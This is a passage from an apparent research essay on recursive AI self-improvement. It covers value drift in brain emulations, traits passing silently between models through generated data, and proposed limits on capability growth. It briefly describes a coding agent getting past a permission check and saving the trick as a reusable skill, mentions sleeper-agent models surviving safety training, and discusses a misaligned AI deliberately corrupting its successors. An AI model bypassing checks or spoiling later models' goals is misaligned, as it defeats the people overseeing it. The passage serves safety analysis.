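Edits to the simulated brain would add to this. For an emulation to have a 90% chance of keeping its values through 1,000 independent edits, each edit could have at most about a 1 in 9,500 chance of changing them. Watching a few altered copies for a year could not show that an edit was that safe. A careful emulation would therefore make few edits and improve itself slowly.

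Caution is less likely to stop emulations from designing other kinds of AI. People expect their values to change with age and mostly don't try to prevent it, so an emulation might accept a change in its values that Salib's metal-bending AI would not. It would understand the risk of building an AI with the wrong goals about as well as human researchers do, and those researchers have mostly gone ahead with building AI.

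### Traits that pass through training data

Salib's argument assumes that a successor's goals may differ from its predecessor's. Recent experiments suggest that some traits carry over unintentionally. Gong and colleagues describe one, known as Subliminal Learning, in which a model passed a trait to another model through data it had generated, even when the trait was not explicit in the data. A developer reading the data could therefore miss the trait.

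An agent can also pass on traits through its saved work. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets past a permission check while fixing a fault. If the agent saves the trick as a reusable skill and scores well with it, the trick will appear in its later work, and a model trained on that work may learn it too. Removing the skill would not then remove the habit. They also cite work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that survived safety training.

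This evidence covers single steps from one model to the next, not a long line of generations. Gong and colleagues caution that similar faults in several descendants don't prove that one passed them to another, since the faults might share some other cause. To tell the difference, a developer has to record where each model's data came from and test the descendants separately.

These results are only slightly reassuring for an AI that wants its goals to survive, because some traits persist but the AI can't rely on those including the ones it values. For people, the results mean that a flaw in one model may reach later models without anyone deciding to pass it on.

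Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single misaligned AI deliberately corrupt all later AIs. This partly conflicts with Salib's prediction, because an AI that could give every successor its own goals would have solved the problem that he expects to make it pause. But an AI could do lasting damage with much less control, since spoiling a successor's goals is easier than reproducing one's own exactly.

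The danger could slow progress by making people more cautious, whatever the AIs prefer. Ord thinks the risks of recursive self-improvement might justify limits on monthly gains in capability, enforced pauses at certain levels, or bans on some approaches. A monthly limit would cap the speed of every route. A required check of each new generation would slow progress most where generations are shortest. A two-week check would add about 15% to a 3.3-month cycle, but would make a one-day cycle fifteen times as long.
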